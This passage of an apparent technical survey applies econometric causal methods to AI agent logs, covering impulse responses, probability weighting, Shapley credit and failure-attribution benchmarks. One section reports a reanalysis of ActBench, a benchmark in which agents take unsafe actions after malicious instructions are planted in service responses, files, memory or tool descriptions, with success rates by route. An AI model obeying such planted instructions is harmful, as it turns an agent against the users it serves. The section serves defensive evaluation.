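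Leaving out a variable can cause similar errors. *Humble VARs* (Barnichon, Mesters and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model economy in which interest rates affect output partly through borrowing. One lag is enough to describe this economy exactly if borrowing is included, but no finite number of lags is enough if it is left out. An agent's history is text, so any list of measured quantities leaves out a great deal. If the agent copies a wrong account number at step 5 and first uses it at step 45, an autoregression that tracks only error counts and passed tests cannot carry the mistake forward, but a local projection at horizon 40 can still detect its effect.

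The local projection therefore seems the better default for agents, especially since its main weakness is less serious with thousands of runs than with the 156 quarters of monetary data in *Humble VARs*. For smaller samples, Barnichon and colleagues propose choosing the autoregression whose curve is closest to a local projection fitted to separate data.

### What a straight line recovers

A local projection fits a straight line, and agents aren't linear. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that the coefficient still has a causal meaning if the researcher observes a true shock, independent of everything else that affects the outcome. It equals

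$$b_h=\int\omega(x)\,\Psi_h'(x)\,dx,\qquad \omega(x)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb 1[X\ge x],\,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The marginal effect $\Psi_h'(x)$ is how much the average outcome changes when a shock of size $x$ becomes slightly larger. The weights $\omega(x)$ are never negative, add up to one, and are largest near the average shock. If all the marginal effects have the same sign, the coefficient has that sign too. The result also holds for yes-or-no outcomes and for shocks that take only a few values.

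For example, suppose a tool fails zero, one or two times in a row, at random and equally often, and the agent's success rates are 80%, 80% and 20%. The first failure doesn't change the success rate, and the second lowers it by 60 points. The regression weights these two effects equally and estimates a loss of 30 points per failure. If the same agent instead sees no failure in 80% of calls, one in 10% and two in 10%, the weights become 0.59 and 0.41, and the estimated loss falls to 25 points per failure.

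Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller therefore recommend plotting the weights, which depend only on the shocks, not the outcome. When they did this for one series of news about US defence spending, large increases had heavy weight because of the start of the Korean War, so estimates from that series are of little use for predicting the effects of cuts.

Positive weights don't prevent effects in opposite directions from cancelling. In the earlier time-limit example, where errors in both directions do harm, a straight line fitted to symmetric errors has a slope of zero. This problem doesn't arise with a yes-or-no action, because the only possible change is from 0 to 1 and the coefficient is the difference between two averages.

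### When the agent had reasons for its action

An agent's decision to check the policy depends on the history, so it is not a shock. The researcher can try to remove that dependence with controls, but Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that linear controls may not be enough. If a nonlinear function of the controls can predict the part of $X$ that remains after a linear prediction, some of the weights can be negative.

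The invented example below has the same number of tasks at each difficulty. Checking never does harm, and it raises the success rate by an average of 10 percentage points.

| Difficulty score | Chance that the agent checks | Success without checking | Success with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 40% | 70% |

Comparing runs with and without a check gives a loss of 12 points, because the agent mostly checks on harder tasks. Adding the difficulty score to the regression as a linear control only reduces the estimated loss to 10 points. The best straight line through the chances of checking predicts 20%, 65% and 110%, from easiest to hardest. On the hardest tasks, a run with a check therefore counts as having checked less than expected, so the regression gives the benefit of checking there a negative weight. Treating the three difficulties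 as separate categories gives the correct estimate, a gain of 10 points.

Real histories are too varied to fit into three categories. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller suggest testing whether squares and combinations of the controls improve the prediction of $X$, but no such test can cover everything in a long text.

A better solution is to use the agent's own probabilities. If the log records the model's probability $p$ of checking, the researcher can replace $X$ with the surprise $X-p$. Its expected value is zero for every history, which is how Rambachan and Shephard define a shock. The coefficient is then an average of the effects at different histories, weighted by $p(1-p)$. These weights are always positive and are largest where $p$ is near $1/2$.

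### Methods that infer the shock from its statistics

If the logs record neither a shock nor a probability, a researcher might try one of two methods that economists use to infer shocks from statistical patterns. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that both methods depend heavily on linearity.

One method compares periods when the hidden shock varied more with periods when it varied less. For agents, this might mean comparing logs from high and low temperatures. But unless the system is linear, a wider spread of shocks doesn't show the effect of a shock in a particular direction. The method can produce a nonzero estimate where there is no effect, or a negative estimate where every true effect is positive. Temperature also changes every step of the run and can change the agent's overall quality, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, so this comparison wouldn't be valid even if the system were linear.

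The other method looks for combinations of the data that are statistically independent and treats them as the shocks. It requires that at most one shock be normally distributed. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller give an example with two normally distributed shocks, $X$ and $U$. The first measured quantity is $X+U$, and the second is a slightly curved function of $X-U$. These two quantities are independent, so the method treats each as a shock. It attributes all the variation in the first quantity to one shock, although each true shock causes half. No one could detect the mistake from the data. The method could label almost anything a shock if it were applied to numerical summaries of an agent's steps.

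### Weighting by the probability of the action

Known probabilities also allow an estimate without any regression. To find the average outcome if the agent always took action $a$ at step $t$, the researcher uses only the runs in which it did, and divides each outcome by the probability of that action:

$$\hat\mu_h(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbb 1[A_{it}=a]\;Y_{i,t+h}}{p(a\mid h_{it})}.$$

If the agent checks the policy in only 5% of runs from a certain history, each of those runs counts as 20. In the example above, with 1,000 tasks of each difficulty, the 50 easy runs with a check count as 1,000. The 950 medium runs with a check also count as 1,000, and so do the 950 hard runs. The weighted success rates are 70% with a check and 60% without one, which gives the correct gain of 10 percentage points.

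Researchers who study health apps use the same idea in micro-randomized trials, which repeatedly randomize a treatment for each person. An app might decide several times a week, with known probabilities, whether to send a message. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) extends the method to several kinds of message and to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the person opens the app.

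When their outcome covers several decision points, they also weight by the probabilities of the later decisions, because they want the effect of one message followed by no others. An impulse response for an agent doesn't need these extra weights, since the agent's later steps are part of the effect and already follow the policy of interest in the log. Avoiding the extra weights helps, because requiring a particular choice with probability one half at each of ten later steps would multiply the weight by 1,024.

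Every action in the comparison must have had some chance of occurring. In the earlier example, where a hidden flag tells an agent which database to use, the recorded probability of the agent's choice would be 1 in every run, so the researcher could see that the log allows no comparison. If the researcher instead estimated the probability from the incomplete log, it would be one half, and the estimated effect would wrongly be zero.

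Very small probabilities make the estimate noisy. At $p=0.01$, one run counts as 100, so a single lucky success can change the result. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes a common remedy, multiplying each weight by a probability that depends only on a few chosen facts, such as task difficulty. The weighted data then look as if the action had been randomized with that probability, and the weights usually stay closer to one.

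### What the log has to contain

An agent's action is a piece of text, and the same text rarely occurs twice. If a response has 100 tokens and the model chose each with probability 0.9, the probability of the whole response is about one in 38,000. Weighting by such small probabilities is unworkable, so the researcher has to sort actions into classes, such as "issue the refund" and "ask a supervisor".

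The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of every text in it, including every line of reasoning that could lead there. The log doesn't contain this number, even if it records the probability of each token. A researcher with access to the model can estimate it by resampling the step, perhaps 50 times, and counting how often each class appears. This takes much less computation than a full replay because it needs no copy of the environment and no continuations, but it works poorly for classes that the model rarely chooses. The classes also need to be reasonably uniform, because the effect of "ask a supervisor" is an average over all the ways the agent asks, and a vague question may have a different effect from a precise one.

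Hosted models may not expose their token probabilities or their reasoning. The runs in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a study of how to estimate agents' uncertainty, include the text of each action but no clearly separate reasoning. The study therefore measures uncertainty by the average log probability of the action's tokens. This average may help flag doubtful steps, but it is not the probability of a class, so it can't be used as one in the weights.

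When the logs don't record the probability of an action, the researcher has to model it from the history. *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) states that this model must be correct. A correct model is plausible for an app whose designers wrote the randomization rule, but much less so for a language model that reads thousands of words before it acts.

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by recording more when the agent runs. Mahale argues that a provider's records determine which effects anyone can estimate later, and proposes that logs of high-risk systems include the random draws behind each step. For average effects, the class probabilities and the model's full input would be enough. The law doesn't yet require either kind of record. According to Mahale, people affected by certain AI decisions in the EU have had a right to an explanation since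 August 2026, but legislators postponed until December 2027 the logging duties that could support such an explanation.

### Runs that end early

A harmful step can look helpful if its effect at a horizon of ten steps is estimated only from runs that are still going ten steps later. Suppose half of an agent's runs are robust and would pass 90% of the tests at step 20, while the other half are fragile and would pass 50%. A bad edit at step 10 does nothing to the robust runs but crashes the fragile ones before step 20. Among the runs that reach step 20, the average pass rate is 90% with the edit and 70% without it. The edit appears to raise the pass rate by 20 points only because the crashed runs are left out of the average.

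The bias can also go the other way. Agents that work well may finish early, so the runs still active at step 60 may mostly be the ones going badly. If a useful step helps the easier runs finish, the remaining runs will look worse.

A researcher can safely select runs by something that happened before the step. Lin and Qian include only the moments when a person was available to receive a message, and a researcher can likewise include only the runs that reached step 10. The result then describes those runs. To avoid selecting on what happens after the step, the researcher needs an outcome that has a value for every run, whether or not the run has ended. Final success and whether a wrong refund has gone out both meet this condition. For the share of tests passed, the researcher could test the code as it stood when the run stopped, or count a crash as zero, and should report which.

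### A pattern that came from the benchmark

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a pattern in logs can look like a cause. They analyzed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that tests whether agents take unsafe actions when someone plants malicious instructions in their input. They examined whether it matters where the instructions arrive, and could classify 266 of the 300 pairs of tasks. The instructions came in a service's response in 225 pairs, and from local files, stored memory or tool descriptions in the other 41.

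Service responses carried the instructions in 84.9% of the runs that ended in an unsafe action, mostly because the benchmark's designers had used them in 84.6% of the classified tasks. Attacks through services succeeded only slightly more often than the others, at 57.9% compared with 56.5%.

After adjusting for the method of attack and the kind of risk, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. The adjustment is based on little evidence, because only one method of attack occurred with both routes, and just 12 of its task pairs used the local route. For the other methods, the log has no data for comparing the two routes.

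Pakhomov and Nijkamp also couldn't fix the problem by looking only at runs in which the agent had seen the instructions. They located the first exposure in 96.7% of the service runs but only 69.3% of the local runs. Among the runs with a located exposure, the order reversed, with success rates of 58.5% for services and 65.8% for the local routes. The two groups of tasks evidently differed before anyone added an attack, since agents failed 13.5% of the harmless versions in the service group and 8.8% in the local group. They concluded that the data couldn't answer their question.

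An experiment could test whether the placement of instructions affects the outcome by randomizing where the same instructions appear in each task. Without such an experiment, a researcher should at least compare a category's share of failures with its share of all runs, and test for a difference in an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect.

### Newer local projections

Recent methods combine regression with weighting. For a yes-or-no action with known probability $p$, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller describe a standard version that averages the following quantity over all runs:

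$$\hat g(1,W)-\hat g(0,W)+\left[\frac{X}{p}-\frac{1-X}{1-p}\right]\big(Y-\hat g(X,W)\big).$$

Here $\hat g$ predicts the outcome from the action and the controls, and may be any machine-learning model. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the last term corrects it using weighted prediction errors. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. When the probabilities are recorded, a good predictor makes the estimate more precise, and even a poor one doesn't bias it, provided the researcher trains the predictor on other runs. *Divergent Paths* estimates an agent's chance of success at any step from the history and a few finished runs of the same task. The estimate from before the step could serve as a control, but a later one could not, because it would already include part of the effect.

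*Semiparametric Local Projections* (Gonçalves, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) develops a doubly robust method for shocks that vary in size. It estimates how the average outcome would change if every shock were larger by a fixed amount $\delta$. It replaces $1/p$ with a ratio that measures how much more or less common each shock value would become after such a shift. The method allows almost any nonlinear response. It also handles large shocks in systems whose state depends on their own past, where the usual state-dependent regressions give incorrect estimates.

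The shock must be independent over time and simply add to what the history predicts. The researcher also needs the right controls and enough data to estimate the average outcome without assuming its shape. Random delays in a tool's response could satisfy these conditions, but adding $\delta$ to "issue the refund" is meaningless. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller doubt that economists have enough data for such flexible methods, but a large collection of agent logs might provide enough.

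State-dependent local projections are simpler. They estimate a separate response for each state, such as recessions and expansions, or runs in which the agent has and hasn't already caught an error. The state must be the one before the shock, and the response includes any later change of state. Zhiheng You (2026), in *How Well Are State-Dependent Local Projections Capturing Nonlinearities?*, tests several versions on a model economy in which the true response to a shock of size $\delta$ in state $s$ is

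$$\text{response}=k_h\delta+a_hs\,\delta+q_h\delta^2.$$

An ordinary local projection recovers only the first term when positive and negative shocks are equally common. Estimating separate responses for positive and negative shocks helps mainly when shocks are large, while estimating them separately by state helps mainly in extreme states, and only if the researcher measures the state well. The paper recommends adding both the squared shock and the product of shock and state to the regression, because the estimates with both terms came closest to the true response.

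That advice is in tension with a warning from Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller. If the true response isn't quadratic, a regression with a squared term can give the wrong sign for large shocks, even when every true effect has the same sign. A linear regression is safer for estimating one average effect, while the extra terms are useful for exploring how the effect varies. For yes-or-no actions, the squared term adds nothing, so only the state matters.

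All these regressions need suitable standard errors. You's paper finds that a common shortcut, which treats the errors as unrelated from one period to the next, can fail once the regression includes nonlinear terms. Agent logs have a more obvious form of dependence, because every step of a run shares the same final outcome. A log of 1,000 runs with 50 steps each therefore contains at most 1,000 independent outcomes, not 50,000, and fewer if many runs attempt the same task.

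## How is one outcome divided among many steps?

When a run ends in a loss, several decisions may have made the loss more likely, and an investigator may want to know how much each contributed. Economists ask the same question when they study how much of the inflation of 2021 and 2022 came from supply and how much from demand. They answer it with a historical decomposition, which expresses the actual path of a series as a baseline plus the contributions of past shocks.

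### Writing a path as a sum of shocks

In the earlier example, $y_t=0.8\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, a series that starts at $y_0$ has this value after three periods:

$$y_3=0.512\,y_0+0.64\,\varepsilon_1+0.8\,\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3.$$

The term with $y_0$ is the baseline, the value the series would have reached without any shocks. Every other term is a shock multiplied by the impulse response for the number of steps since that shock. If $y_0=0$ and the shocks are 1, −0.5 and 2, their contributions are 0.64, −0.40 and 2, which add up to the observed 2.24. *Power play* (2026), a study of European electricity markets, also starts its sum at a chosen date, because its data are too persistent for the usual version, which goes back indefinitely.

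*Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) distinguishes this from a variance decomposition, which divides the variance of forecast errors. A kind of shock that usually matters a lot may have contributed almost nothing in a particular year because it happened to be close to zero.

The division is unique only if the model is linear and the researcher has identified the shocks. In a model of several variables, each forecast error mixes several shocks. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) shows that different ways of separating them give different contributions, although the contributions always add up to the forecast error. *Instrumental Variable Identification of Dynamic Variance Decompositions* (2020) gives conditions under which the data determine a single answer, such as having an error-free measure of the shock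 or data with enough information to recover it. Otherwise the data only narrow the answer to a range.

The baseline can also make the attribution unreliable. In *What Drives the Recent Surge in Inflation?*, Bergholt, Canova and colleagues (2025) estimated a small model of US output and inflation and compared three versions with almost identical impulse responses. One version attributed the inflation surge mainly to supply, another mainly to demand, and the third to both equally. The data leave the baseline very uncertain, and the shocks must account for whatever the baseline doesn't explain.

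In a nonlinear model, the contributions may not add up to the outcome. If $y=\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ and both shocks equal 2, there is no obvious way to divide the 4 between them. *Historical Decompositions for Nonlinear Vector Autoregression Models* (Wong, 2017) examines a model of the US economy that switches between two credit regimes. An older method measures the contribution of each kind of shock by how much the forecast changes when one learns that kind of shock and leaves the others random. In this model, the sum of those contributions falls short of or exceeds the actual path, and the gap varies most around recessions, when the regime tends to switch.

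Wong's own formula is exact because it takes the sequence of regimes as given, and the model is linear within each regime. But if a shock pushed the economy into a different regime, the formula doesn't attribute the switch to that shock. Two methods can therefore divide the same path differently, and shares that add up exactly to the total aren't necessarily right. *Nonlinear Forecast Error Variance Decompositions with Hermite Polynomials* instead keeps separate joint terms for shocks that interact.

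### The sum of an agent's step effects

For an agent, the baseline is $V_1$, the expected outcome before the first step, and the step effects add up to the rest:

$$Y-V_1=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_{t+1}-V_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t .$$

In the linear series, learning $\varepsilon_1$ changes the expected value of $y_3$ by $0.64\,\varepsilon_1$, so this method gives the same contributions as the historical decomposition. The method stays exact for a nonlinear agent because it measures each step's effect from the expected value after the previous step. However, the shares depend on the order of the steps.

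He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, prove the identity for any bounded outcome. They assume that the log determines everything the agent saw, which fails if the software silently drops part of the history. An error in the estimated baseline, $V_1$, matters less here than in the inflation models because it alters only the first step's effect and the total.

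The effects of individual steps can add up exactly and still be too small or noisy to measure. He et al. estimated 190 effects in runs where a coding agent had to find the files that needed changing, using eight continuations per point. About 5% of the effects were significant at the 5% level, as expected from chance alone, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They conclude that the uncertainty comes mostly from the task rather than from particular steps. That may be true of finding files, but eight continuations can reveal only very large effects, so the experiment provides little evidence about moderate ones.

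### Skill and luck

A step effect combines what the agent did with how the environment responded. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who each buy a lottery ticket. One wins a million dollars, but both choices were equally good beforehand. The paper treats the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, called nature, which have their own effects.

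Let $Q_t=E[Y\mid h_t,a_t]$ be the expected outcome once the agent has acted but before the environment has replied. Adding and subtracting $Q_t$ gives

$$\delta_t=\underbrace{(Q_t-V_t)}_{\text{agent's action}}+\underbrace{(V_{t+1}-Q_t)}_{\text{environment's reply}} .$$

Both parts average zero over what could have happened at each step. The agent's part is the advantage function of reinforcement learning. *CAPO* (2026), a training method for agents, computes it for a complete response, including both reasoning and tool calls. Pan and Schölkopf's general formula also allows for rewards along the way and gives later rewards less weight, but neither feature is needed when there is only a single final outcome.

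Suppose a support agent checks the refund policy half the time and otherwise decides from memory. Deciding from memory leads to a bad refund with probability 0.60. When the agent checks, the policy tool works in 80% of calls, and the probability of a bad refund is then 0.05. In the other 20%, the tool times out and the probability is 0.80, because the agent usually pays anyway. The risk of a bad refund is therefore $0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.80=0.20$ if the agent checks, and $0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.60=0.40$ before it chooses. In the recorded run, the agent checked, the tool timed out, and the agent paid.

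| Event | Chance of a bad refund afterwards | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | | |
| The agent checks the policy | 0.20 | −0.20 | Agent |
| The tool times out | 0.80 | +0.60 | Environment |
| The agent pays anyway | 1.00 | +0.20 | Agent |

The undivided effect of the policy check is +0.40, which makes a sensible action look harmful. When we separate out the reply, the agent's two contributions cancel and the timeout accounts for the whole 0.60 increase.

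Paying without seeing the policy gets only 0.20, but this doesn't show that the agent acted correctly. The value is small because the advantage compares paying with what this agent usually does, and it pays 80% of the time after a timeout.

The environment's part measures only chance, so it can't reveal a tool that is reliably bad. If the policy tool timed out on every call, $Q_t$ would already include the timeout, and the reply would have no effect. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses this fact, since an action that can lead to only one next state determines the next step value by itself. He and colleagues suggest improving planning when the agent's part is large and improving tools when the environment's part is large. But in their tests, each of 100 tool calls gave the same output every time it was repeated, so the environment's part would be zero however good or bad the tools were.

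Some training methods don't separate the action's effect from the environment's. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) attributes the whole change in predicted success to the action. If the predictions are accurate, this adds noise but no systematic error over many runs, because the environment's part averages zero after any given action. In a single run, however, it would attribute the effect of the timeout to the agent.

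### Two errors that matter only together

Suppose an agent might misread the refund limit and later skip the check that would have caught the mistake. Each error occurs independently with probability 0.3, and the run fails only if both occur. In the recorded run, the agent made both errors, and failure counts as 1.

Before the run, the chance of failure was $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. After the misreading it was 0.30, and after the skipped check it was 1. The step effects are therefore 0.21 and 0.70, which add up to 0.91.

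The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the same total without regard to time. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of failure when the steps in the set $S$ stay as recorded and the agent draws the others again. Here $v$ is 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.30 with either one kept, and 1 with both. A step's Shapley value is the amount it adds to $v$, averaged over every order in which one could fix the steps:

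$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

With two steps there are two orders, so each step gets

$$\tfrac12(0.30-0.09)+\tfrac12(1-0.30)=0.455.$$

The two methods differ only in how they assign the interaction. Each error alone raises the chance of failure by 0.21, or 0.42 for the two. The remaining 0.49 is the interaction, which arises only when both errors occur. Time order assigns all of it to the later step, while the Shapley value splits it equally. The older method that Wong examines would leave it as a remainder. Undoing one error at a time counts the interaction twice, because each correction lowers the chance of failure by 0.70, for a total of 1.40.

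Shah's artificial model of this kind also has a third step that does nothing. The Shapley estimator gave the two steps that matter 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each, and gave the third roughly zero. The estimates summed to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. This shows that the software estimates Shapley values well in a small case, but it can't show that an equal split is right.

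The gap between 0.21 and 0.70 also depends on the scale, because both errors multiplied the chance of failure by the same factor, about 3.3. *GraphHCA* measures credit by changes in the logarithm of the chance of success, which also add up along a run. Applying the same measure to failure would give the two errors equal credit in either order. But it would also give equal weight to a rise from 0.1% to 1% and a rise from 10% to 100%, which people would rarely consider equally harmful.

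### The case for each division

Crediting steps in time order matches what was known at each moment. After the misreading, the run still had a 70% chance of ending well, and skipping the check removed that chance. Each step's value also comes from a history that occurred, so the researcher never has to construct an artificial one. Knowing how much depended on the check helps someone decide where to put a safeguard.

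However, the order of the steps can be arbitrary. If two assistants work in parallel and one finishes a second earlier, swapping their finishing times would swap their credits. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in banks' forecasting models, where each order of changing the inputs gives an exact but different division. Averaging over all orders makes the division independent of the order.

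The Shapley value also has a formal justification. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) points out that it is the only division with all four standard properties: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable steps get equal credit, a step that never changes anything gets none, and a step's credit for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its credits for each. The two sides disagree about whether steps in a run should count as interchangeable when one came before the other.

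In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) give an example in which dividing credit in time order seems to miss something. An agent first picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action decides whether it succeeds, and on the luck branch, a coin toss does. An agent that acts at random succeeds half of the time on either branch, so picking the skill branch has an advantage of zero. When a run on the skill branch succeeds, the last action therefore gets the entire 0.50. In a version with only these two choices, their method gives 0.125 to the choice of branch and 0.375 to the last action, because the right last action was worth more on the skill branch. A reasonable reply is that an agent acting at random had no reason to prefer that branch.

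A more serious difficulty is that computing Shapley values can require impossible combinations of steps. To find $v$ with only the later step kept, the researcher has to redraw the earlier step but keep the later action, which may no longer make sense. For example, the later action might be a payment call, but in the redrawn step the agent decides to ask a supervisor. Li and colleagues keep a recorded action only if the altered run reaches the same state as the original, and otherwise let the agent choose again.

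This works in small games, but a language model's state includes its whole text, and a redrawn step almost never repeats the original word for word. Read strictly, the rule would therefore almost never keep the later step after a change to the earlier one. In the example of the two errors, $v$ with only the skipped check kept would fall from 0.30 to 0.09, and the two errors would no longer receive equal shares.

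| Division of the 0.91 | Misreading | Skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value, later step always kept | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Shapley value, later step kept only after identical text | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The researcher could treat all misreadings of the limit as the same state, which restores 0.455 for each, but this requires deciding which texts are equivalent. Time order seems the better default for a single run of a language-model agent, since it needs no such decision. The Shapley value makes more sense for parallel work, or for steps that can vary separately.

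### What Shapley sampling costs

An exact Shapley calculation for a run of $T$ steps evaluates all $2^T$ combinations of kept and redrawn steps, which is about a million for 20 steps. In practice, researchers sample random orderings of the steps and average what each step adds to the outcome.

For a run of 50 steps with success rates near one half, 200 random orders with one re-run per combination would take 10,000 re-runs and give each credit a standard error of about 0.05. Estimating step values with 200 continuations from each of 50 points takes the same number and is about as precise, but those continuations start halfway through the run on average. A random combination usually redraws something near the beginning, so sampled Shapley values take about twice as much computation. They need even more if a step's contribution varies a lot between orders. Shah also estimates a combination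 afresh each time it appears, because reusing the old estimate would make the intervals falsely narrow.

Sampling a fixed share of all combinations saves less computation. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) assigns Shapley values to the tools available to an agent, ignoring the order in which the agent calls them. With eight tools, it tests about 130 of the 256 possible combinations. With 20 tools, testing the same share would mean more than 500,000 combinations.

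### Contribution and fault

Neither division shows whether a step was a mistake, because a correct step can lower the chance of success. He and colleagues describe a search that returns nothing and leads a coding agent to abandon the right directory. The search added no content to the history and may have been reasonable, yet it could have decided the outcome. In their opposite example, the agent reads a long file, which adds thousands of tokens to the history but doesn't change what the agent does afterwards.

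An error can also make no difference to the outcome. Suppose the run fails if either of two steps goes wrong, each again with probability 0.3, and both go wrong. The first error raises the chance of failure from 0.51 to 1, so its step effect is 0.49. The second has a step effect of zero because the run was already certain to fail. The Shapley value gives each error 0.245. An investigator who looked only at step effects would overlook the second error, although it would be enough to make another run fail. People reviewing the transcript might all correctly mark it as a defect, but their agreement doesn't measure its effect on this outcome.

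Judging fault requires a standard for what the agent should have done with the information it had. A researcher can set part of that standard by choosing what to compare the agent with. Li and colleagues assigned credit in a small maze where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Nearly every step got a similar share of the credit when they compared the agent with random behaviour. When they instead used a simple navigator that already knew the way once the door was open, the steps after the door got almost none. The credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong.

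A company could likewise compare its support agent with one that always follows the refund rules. The credits would then show how much each breach contributed to the loss, though a harmless breach would receive zero credit.

Fault is harder to assign when several agents share a task. Suppose one agent writes down a wrong account number and another pays without checking it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) divides an action's total effect into one part that works through later agents' actions and another that works through changes in the environment. It then uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents. This could show how much of the wrong number's effect passed through the paying agent, but whether that agent should have checked the number depends on its job.

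## Do cheaper attribution methods find the same steps?

Measuring step values by replay can take hundreds of continuations per run. Methods that use only the log need far less computation, and one of the most accurate makes about nine language model calls per failed run. If these methods found the same steps as replay, few people would need to re-run anything.

### What a transcript judge looks for

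Many of the cheaper methods use a language model as a judge to read the transcript and pick out the decisive step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, defines that step as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into success. Annotators marked one decisive step in each run, and a judge's answer is correct only if it matches theirs.

The best of the benchmark's three original judging methods named the right agent in about 54% of runs but the right step in only about 14%. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the algorithm-generated runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the hand-crafted runs, which average 29. There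 were only 28 hand-crafted runs, so one run changes the result by 3.6 percentage points.

A judge doesn't carry out the correction to see whether it works. According to its own description, a recent method cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp has the judge estimate a correction's effect by reasoning over the log. The labels in Who&When are also people's judgements. A high score therefore means that a judge agrees with the annotators, and both could be wrong about what the correction would have done.

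The step that meets the definition can also have a small effect. In the earlier example of the misread refund limit and the skipped check, the run failed only because the agent made both errors. Correcting either one would have saved the run, so the misreading meets the definition because it came first, even though it had the smaller step effect. If either error alone had been enough to ruin the run, correcting only one would not have saved it, and no step would meet the definition.

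### Following an error through the log

A judge can easily mistake a consequence of an error for the error itself. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by drawing a graph of the run, with arrows from each step to the later steps that depend on it. Some arrows follow fixed conventions, such as the one from a tool call to its result. A language model adds others where a step uses an earlier value or conclusion. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and which later steps adopted or corrected it, and chooses among the candidates.

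In one run, agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. Step 12 retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. Step 16 left that film out and used the eleventh instead, and step 19 reported five shared films when there were six. The arrows lead from step 12 to 16 to 19. The method chose step 16, as the annotators had, because that step misread a correct table.

With three different language models, the method found the annotated step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When runs, 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points more than the best competing method. When Deng and colleagues hid the arrows from the final comparison but kept the same candidates, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The method still did poorly on long runs, finding the annotated step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

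An arrow shows that a later step used earlier information, but the run might have gone the same way without that information. For example, a coding agent may quote a search result and then make an edit it would have made anyway. The judge is still guessing what a correction would do, though the graph gives it better evidence.

### Injected errors and natural failures

*Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, gets its labels from an experiment. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts one error, and lets the run continue until it fails. The pipeline produced 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues found the injected step 76.3% to 80.3% of the time, far more often than they found the annotated step in Who&When.

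An injected error is easier to grade because the researchers know where they put it and the original run shows that the task could succeed without it. In a natural failure, several steps may have contributed, and an annotator has to imagine what would have happened after correcting each one. The label on an injected error is still less reliable if the agent sometimes fails without the error. If the agent fails in a fifth of unaltered continuations from some point, a harmless insertion there will also be followed by failure a fifth of the time, which placebo continuations would reveal.

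An injected error may also be easier to find for reasons mostly unrelated to its effect. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and short strings of letters they contain. It takes about nine milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor. The table compares its exact-step accuracy with that of an untrained language model and two trivial rules.

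| Method | Injected errors, Who&When Pro | Natural failures, TraceElephant | Natural failures, CatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based ranker, trained on each benchmark | 88.5% | 27.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no training on the benchmark | 62.3% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Random step | 31.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| Always the last step | 29.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The ranker had thousands of training examples for injected errors and only one or two hundred on the other benchmarks. This could explain part of its advantage on injected errors, but the untrained model shows a similar gap. Run length isn't the whole explanation either, because the CatchBench runs average only about nine steps.

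The ranker probably learned what an inserted step looks like. When Duan and colleagues removed the task descriptions and masked the content words, it still found 86.8% of the injected steps, although little of the mistake could have remained visible. On agent software it hadn't seen in training, it found 49.0%, about the same as always choosing the last step (49.4%).

Long natural failures are the hardest case. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 of them, averaging 156 steps. Five existing methods, all run with the same language model, found the annotated step in 30% to 36% of Who&When runs but only 3% to 13% of LongRCA Bench runs. A new method, which retrieves suspicious steps and then compares them with earlier instructions, reached 24.1%.

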